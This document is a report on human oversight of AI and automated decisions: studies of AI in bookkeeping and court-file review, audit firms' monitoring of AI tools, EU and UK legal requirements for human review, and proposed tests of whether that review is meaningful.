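Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied generative AI in everyday bookkeeping. They surveyed 277 accountants, and a company that sells AI-based accounting software gave them records of hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. The software sorts transactions into categories, summarises contracts and looks for anomalies.

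*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives the main results:

- Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't.
- Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week.
- They finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, about two weeks after the end of the month instead of three.
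- Their ledgers were 12% more detailed, as measured by the number of different accounts they used to classify transactions.

These comparisons can't establish how much of the difference AI caused, because the firms in Choi and Xie's data had chosen to use AI, as the two researchers acknowledge in the registration of a planned experiment. A well-run firm might both adopt new software early and close its books quickly. In a pilot for the experiment, participants randomly assigned AI assistance categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This is better evidence that AI helps with accuracy, though only for one bookkeeping task.

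The level of detail in a ledger is also an imperfect measure of its quality. Splitting "payroll" into wages, bonuses and benefits gives readers more information. But software that files one electricity supplier's bills under three different accounts also makes the ledger more detailed, while making it worse.

Accountants with more experience used the software more for simple categorisation but less for accruals, which require more judgement. Accruals are costs or income that a company records before any money changes hands. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence score was low, whereas junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was marked as uncertain. Junior staff gained less from the software as a result.

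MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions even on uncertain transactions, where the suggested categories varied. A confidence score therefore prevents mistakes only if someone acts on it. A firm could automatically send low-confidence items to a senior accountant instead of relying on a junior one to notice the score.

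This looks like automation bias, while the auditors in the earlier experiment showed the opposite. The tasks may explain the difference, because in both cases the more common mistake was also the easier option. A bookkeeper who accepts a suggested category saves herself work, but an auditor who accepts the AI's estimate has to challenge the client's managers. This is speculative, since nobody has tested the same people on both tasks.

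Good bookkeeping is also a different task from detecting fraud. If an employee bills his company for consulting that never happened, software can correctly file the bill under "consulting", and the accounts will be false even if they are prompt and detailed. More detailed records might help an auditor notice the bill, but the study didn't measure that. Murray reports that accountants used the tools mainly for bookkeeping and that audit was largely untouched.

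*Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process* claims that AI has improved both the quality and the efficiency of audits. The researchers measured each audit firm's investment in AI by searching employees' résumés for skills such as machine learning. This allows comparisons between many firms, but it can't show whether a particular audit team used an AI tool, or whether the tool found anything the team would have missed.

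### A randomised test on court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested AI assistance on Los Angeles cases in which companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors. If a debtor doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, which orders payment without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so court staff are often the only people likely to notice that a claim is defective. They spend about four minutes on each case.

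The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt that was too old, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, six had defects that should have blocked it, but the court rejected none of the 92 on the requirements the researchers checked.

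The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checked each file against seven requirements. For each requirement, it retrieved the relevant pages, extracted quotations and tables, and confirmed that they appeared in the file. It then recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages.

The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Three research assistants had independently checked every file, and the researchers treated their majority view as the right answer. The tool and the research assistants used the same guidelines, which broke the legal requirements down into smaller questions, so the test measured how well students applied the guidelines, not whether the guidelines were correct.

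Accuracy rose from about 88.3% without the assistant to 93.6% with it. Students with the assistant also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49. The error counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall (the share of real defects that students found) for 204 reviews in each group.

| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI | Wrongly rejected, without and with AI | Defects missed, without and with AI |
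|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment recent enough to sue | 78% | 87% | 88% | 42, 23 | 3, 1 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 26, 9 | 3, 2 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 25, 9 | 6, 7 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 22, 11 | 3, 3 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 10, 4 | No defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 7, 3 | No defects |
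| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 13, 18 | 7, 1 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the assistant, students wrongly rejected 77 items instead of 145 and missed 14 of 89 defects instead of 22. Precision, the share of rejections that were correct, therefore rose from about 32% to 49%. Six of the eight additional defects they found concerned the amount requested. Students also found 82% of the most serious defects, those that should prevent judgment altogether, up from 73%, but this is a difference of one case.

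Which error matters more depends on who is affected. A missed defect can leave a debtor paying money that the court shouldn't have awarded, while a wrongful rejection delays a valid claim and creates extra work for the company and the court. Accuracy scores count both errors equally. A reviewer who approved every item would have made 89 mistakes, slightly fewer than the 91 made by students with the assistant, but would have found no defects.

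Worledge and colleagues also measured the assistant alone. It averaged about 92.7% accuracy, about one point below students who used it, and was more accurate than unassisted students on every requirement. Using the assistant thus clearly made students more accurate, but their advantage over the AI alone was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't publish separate rates of false rejections and missed defects for the AI alone, so a court can't tell which error the students helped to reduce. Students who used the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but accepted some that unassisted students had avoided.

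The size of the study is also unclear. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, but the comparison uses 408, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Court staff might benefit more or less than the students. Staff have more experience, which could help them notice the AI's mistakes, but they have less time. The students also worked from an explicit checklist, which the court doesn't normally use and which may have improved accuracy by itself. At the measured speeds, students needed a little over four minutes to check all seven requirements with the assistant, which is close to the court's current average, and almost six minutes without it. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court. It should include a group with the checklist but no AI, since a checklist is much cheaper than an AI assistant.

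### Why listed requirements suit AI assistance

The assistant was most useful when the answer was somewhere in a long file and easy to recognise. Files averaged about 55 pages. Finding the date of the last payment might mean reading many of them, but checking a highlighted sentence takes seconds. Students saved 30% to 34% of their time on the four requirements that involved searching several pages for a fact. They saved 18% on the chain of ownership, though this estimate was statistically uncertain. That requirement involved working out whether several documents together showed who owned the debt.

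Citations are less helpful when a document, such as a sworn declaration, is missing, because the assistant has nothing to highlight. A reviewer who wants to confirm that it is missing still has to search the file, and she may be tempted to accept the assistant's recommendation instead.

Some audit work resembles this task. An auditor might check whether each of 500 contracts contains a lease, and an AI assistant could take her to the relevant clause. The FRC warns that, in this example, an auditor may mistake a summary of only the leases for a summary of the whole contract and overlook another obligation, such as a promise to pay for repairs. The output about leases would be correct, but the accounts could omit a liability.

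Fraud is harder to detect with a checklist. A forged contract may meet every requirement, and the evidence against it may be outside the file, for example in the supplier's address or the manager's bank account. So the gains in the court study may not carry over to auditors looking for fraud.

### What British audit firms measure

Audit firms are well placed to find out whether their tools help, because they conduct many audits and keep detailed files. But the FRC found that in 2024 none of Britain's six largest firms formally monitored how their tools affected audit quality. They mostly tracked how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences, and one firm also compared usage with targets.

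Usage figures can be misleading. If every team runs a tool but nobody investigates the exceptions it flags, usage is 100% and the tool leads to no findings. A usage target could encourage this.

The firms tested tools before using them, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. Such tests can show that a tool picks out every journal entry posted on a Sunday, but not whether looking at Sunday entries helps auditors find misstatements, or whether an auditor who sees 300 of them will investigate the right one. Only two firms listed a tool's limitations in their approval documents, though others put them in training material.

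These findings describe practices in 2024, and the firms said they were developing better monitoring. The regulator's more recent guidance covers generative AI and AI agents. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (Barbour, 2026) notes that the guidance wasn't a response to identified problems with audit quality. That is mildly reassuring, but firms that don't measure a tool's effect on quality may miss some problems.

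The guidance allows firms to accept a higher risk of faulty AI output if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to catch a material misstatement. This is sensible, because a tool that sometimes makes mistakes but examines every invoice may be better than a careful check of a hundred. But a firm needs to know how many misstatements its teams find with and without the tool to apply this principle with confidence.

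### A test with planted misstatements

An audit firm could measure how AI assistance affects accuracy by planting misstatements in copies of past clients' records, with the clients' names removed. It might add fictitious sales to some files, move expenses into the wrong year in others, and understate expected loan losses in others. It should also include unusual but genuine transactions and some files with no planted errors, so that the test measures false alarms as well as misses.

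The firm would then randomly assign the files to auditors alone, software alone or auditors using the software, and give both groups of auditors the same total budget. The firm should count a misstatement as caught only if the final report identifies it and proposes roughly the right correction. A false invoice that the software flags but the auditor dismisses would not count, because the company's accounts would still be wrong.

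The firm could test for algorithm aversion by telling some auditors that the evidence came from an AI and others that it came from a specialist, and by making the evidence wrong in some files. Auditors who discount the AI's evidence equally whether it is right or wrong are reacting to its source, while those who discount it mainly when it is wrong are using good judgement.

The test would have to be fairly large. If auditors found 50% of planted misstatements without the software and 65% with it, the firm would need about 170 planted misstatements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the same few teams handled many of the files, because results from the same team tend to be similar.

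A cheaper first step would be to run the software on old accounts that companies later had to correct. The firm would know about at least some of the real misstatements, including ones its own auditors had missed. It would also need to run the software on uncorrected accounts to estimate the number of false alarms, although a few of those accounts may contain undiscovered misstatements.

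## Do laws that require a human reviewer reduce errors?

European and British law requires a person to be involved in many decisions about individuals, but none of the main rules limits how many errors the reviewer may miss. Nobody seems to have compared error rates before and after such a rule took effect, so the answer has to be inferred from what the rules require and how well reviewers perform.

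### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit. An organisation can still leave such a decision to software if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

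Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites 2017 guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". A decision therefore still falls under Article 22 if a clerk simply approves every score.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. By the same reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores to banks might be making automated decisions about people it never deals with, even if a bank employee signs each refusal. The test is how much the score influences the outcome, so the rule could also cover an accurate score that staff nearly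 always follow.

In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software had suspended drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low ratings. The breach was the lack of a human decision, so Uber could have broken the rule even if every suspicion had been correct. Uber has appealed. It says people are now involved in these decisions, Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*. Human involvement may satisfy the law, but it doesn't establish that fewer honest drivers lose their accounts.

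The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and public benefits. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the company that provides a system to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The company must also enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias.

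Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They warn that providers may treat their duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias as just adding a notice. A notice may do little, since people in the face-matching experiments followed a program's labels even after researchers told them not to. Workload and training also affect automation bias, but the office using the system controls those, not the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a provider could comply by encouraging reviewers to doubt the software too much, which would replace one kind of error with another.

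For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But both compare the same two pictures, so the second may accept many of the lookalikes that fooled the first, as the police investigator did in the earlier example. Requiring two confirmations also misses more true matches. Untrained volunteers in the earlier experiment recognised 67% of difficult true pairs, so two volunteers judging independently would both recognise only about 45%.

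EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

None of this applies yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The amendment also weakened a separate training duty. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

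### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, under a 2025 law. Organisations can now generally let software make significant decisions alone if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

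The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* applies the same test to police, but only to decisions with an adverse effect on someone. Police can withhold the safeguards from a person if providing them would, for example, prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable, which may be after the decision has caused harm.

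According to draft guidance from the data protection regulator, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), for a review to be "meaningful" the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority to change the outcome. She must review every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Occasional checks aren't enough, and neither is entering data for the software to process. By this standard, the Dakar property valuations would count as automated when officials recorded a home's features and a formula set its value.

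The criteria fit poorly with one of the better designs in British government. Benefits staff who review requests for Universal Credit advances have full authority to decide, but they don't know which requests the model flagged. This protects them against automation bias, but it also means they can't assess the model's output. A sensible regulator would accept that someone who makes their own decision from the evidence is meaningfully involved.

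The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions isn't final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the regulator had promised a final version for summer 2026, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming on 13 November. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected before 2027.

These rules mainly protect people against false accusations. They do little to reduce false negatives, because they don't generally require anyone to examine cases that the software doesn't flag. A reviewer who wrongly clears flagged offenders would increase false negatives.

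### Requiring evidence instead of a person

Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit in 2020 involved a human reviewer. Argueta and colleagues note that the face search returned 243 candidates and that an examiner picked the one the software had ranked ninth. A rule that only required a person to check the software's output might not have prevented the arrest.

The 2024 settlement of his lawsuit instead sets rules for evidence. According to Eurasia Review, Detroit police can't hold a lineup based on a face search alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on the search and a witness's choice from the resulting lineup. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it. Indiana's 2026 law similarly bars a lineup "unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many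 of the known wrongful arrests, because in many of them the witness's choice seems to have been the only evidence besides the face search.

Michigan responded to its false fraud accusations mainly by requiring human review. Associated Press' *State apologizes for fraud fiasco, wants to reduce penalties* (2017) reports that a new law barred the unemployment agency from finding fraud without human verification. But averaging wages had already led to thousands of false findings in cases that involved staff. Requiring the employer's weekly pay records would better address that error. The law also cut the period for which the agency could pursue fraud from six years to three, which may help because claimants and employers are more likely to still have the records.

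New evidence helps because it can be right when the original evidence is misleading. Suppose a candidate from a face search is equally likely to be the burglar or an innocent lookalike. A second examiner would accept 90% of true matches, but also 60% of lookalikes who had already fooled a colleague, because the same resemblance can mislead both examiners. If the second examiner accepts the match, the chance that the candidate is the burglar rises only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose police instead find that the candidate's phone was near the burglary. This would be true of 80% of burglars but only 2% of innocent lookalikes, whose resemblance to the burglar doesn't affect where their phones were. The chance would then rise from 50% to about 98%.

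Police have to check that the additional evidence is independent. Britain's national database consists of custody photographs, so everyone the software could return has been arrested before, and a previous arrest is no reason to prefer one candidate over another. Eurasia Review proposes a useful test: set the software's suggestion aside and ask what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime.

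Evidence rules also have drawbacks. Police may have to drop a correct match if they can't find anything to support it. A vague rule can also allow weak evidence, such as the fact that a suspect lives in the same city as the victim. Detroit makes this less likely by requiring that the evidence be reliable and that a supervisor review it.

### Does human oversight give false reassurance?

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that requirements for human oversight can make matters worse. His argument has four main premises:

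1. Governments rely on human reviewers to catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. People can't do this reliably.
3. The requirement still reassures officials and the public, so it lends legitimacy to flawed tools.
4. When a tool causes harm, the reviewer gets blamed instead of the people who built it or chose to use it.

Governments rely on human reviewers partly to catch mistakes. Article 14 of the AI Act states that human oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Review also has other purposes. Someone accused of fraud is arguably owed an explanation, and a hearing before a person who can change the decision, even if software would be right slightly more often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error to keep power in human hands.

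This reply is a good defence of the right to appeal, but a weaker one of a reviewer who approves a file in 20 seconds and never hears from the person concerned. Appeals can also reduce errors, because the accused person may have evidence that the office lacks, but they help only those who use them. None of the 62,784 findings that Michigan re-examined had been appealed, and the agency reversed 70% of them.

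Green's claim that people can't reliably catch mistakes is too sweeping. Untrained volunteers rejected 79% of false face matches even in the hardest group, and judges in Wisconsin demanded needless bail less often than a formula would have. But fraud analysts who could see a model's score missed about half of the frauds, and people who could overrule a lie-detection model reduced its accuracy to chance. The claim is most convincing when a reviewer has little time and no information beyond what the software used.

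Some evidence suggests that human review gives flawed tools legitimacy. British police forces argued for a lower face-matching threshold partly on the grounds that people would make the final decisions, even though the forces had already used a higher threshold that reduced the bias. The benefits department also cited human decisions as one reason it had minimal concern about disparities in its model. We can't tell whether the police forces or the department would have changed their systems without this argument.

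Blame sometimes shifts to the reviewer, as when a Florida sheriff's office called a wrongful arrest "a people problem", but legal responsibility doesn't necessarily shift too. The Dutch regulator fined Uber, not an employee, and South Wales Police paid damages for its wrongful arrest. Green's point is therefore stronger about how organisations explain their mistakes than about who pays for them.

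Green's argument is strong against rules that require only a person's presence, but weaker against rules that also require new evidence or proof that the reviewer can do the job. Green himself wants agencies to show that evidence supports their proposed oversight before they adopt an algorithm.

### How can an office test whether review is meaningful?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess human oversight. Asking organisations about it isn't enough either. In a survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of those using AI said they check its output, but that doesn't show how many mistakes they catch. An office could measure four things instead.

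| What the law requires | What to measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Override rate, the share of recommendations the reviewer rejects | It can be low because the software is good |
| Real influence on the outcome | Accuracy of overrides, the share that are correct | It leaves out the mistakes she accepts |
| Consideration of the relevant data | Time per case, and which documents she opens | She may spend a long time on the wrong document |
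| Awareness of automation bias | Share of planted errors she catches | It covers only errors the designers thought of |

The override rate is the easiest measure to calculate, and the law seems to encourage its use. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier guidance that reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. But a low override rate can't by itself show that reviewers are careless. Three invented offices, each with 1,000 flagged claims, can illustrate why.

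| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims among the flags | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Flags overridden | 20 | 20 | 300 |
| Honest claimants correctly cleared | 18 | 18 | 160 |
| Frauds wrongly cleared | 2 | 2 | 140 |
| Honest claimants still accused | 2 | 382 | 240 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Accuracy of overrides | 90% | 90% | 53% |

Offices A and B have the same override rate and the same accuracy when they override, but A catches 90% of the false flags and B catches under 5%. Office C overrides flags much more often, but its reviewers are only somewhat better than chance, because 40% of their overrides would have been correct if they had picked claims to clear at random.

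Reviewers may agree with software because they would have made the same decision without it, rather than because they defer to it. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, so most of the agreement didn't come from deference. An office can run the same test by hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases. It shouldn't set a target for how often reviewers override the software, because they could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations.

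To measure how accurate overrides are, an office has to know which flags were correct. It should reinvestigate random samples of both the flags its reviewers rejected and the flags they accepted, using new evidence such as a call to the employer. If it checks only the rejected flags, it will miss honest claimants whose flags were accepted, like the 382 at Office B.

Time per case can show that a proper review was impossible. A reviewer with 200 flags in a seven-hour day has at most 126 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks. If she needs to read a ten-page bank statement for each flag, the office can conclude without testing anyone that most reviews are inadequate. More time doesn't guarantee a better review, though. Records of what reviewers did are useful only if someone examines them, and only 12 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales could show that they had done the minimum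 required audits of their face searches.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch, provided the office plants some disguised frauds as well as false flags and makes sure that no test case leads to a real penalty. More tests give a more precise estimate. If reviewers catch eight of ten planted false flags, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If they catch 45 of 60, the range narrows to about 63% to 84%.

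Courts may find such records more useful than evidence about a single case. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one decision can't establish automation bias, since a reviewer may agree with the software for good reasons. They propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. Many of those standards are still in development, so their drafters could include tests like these before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.
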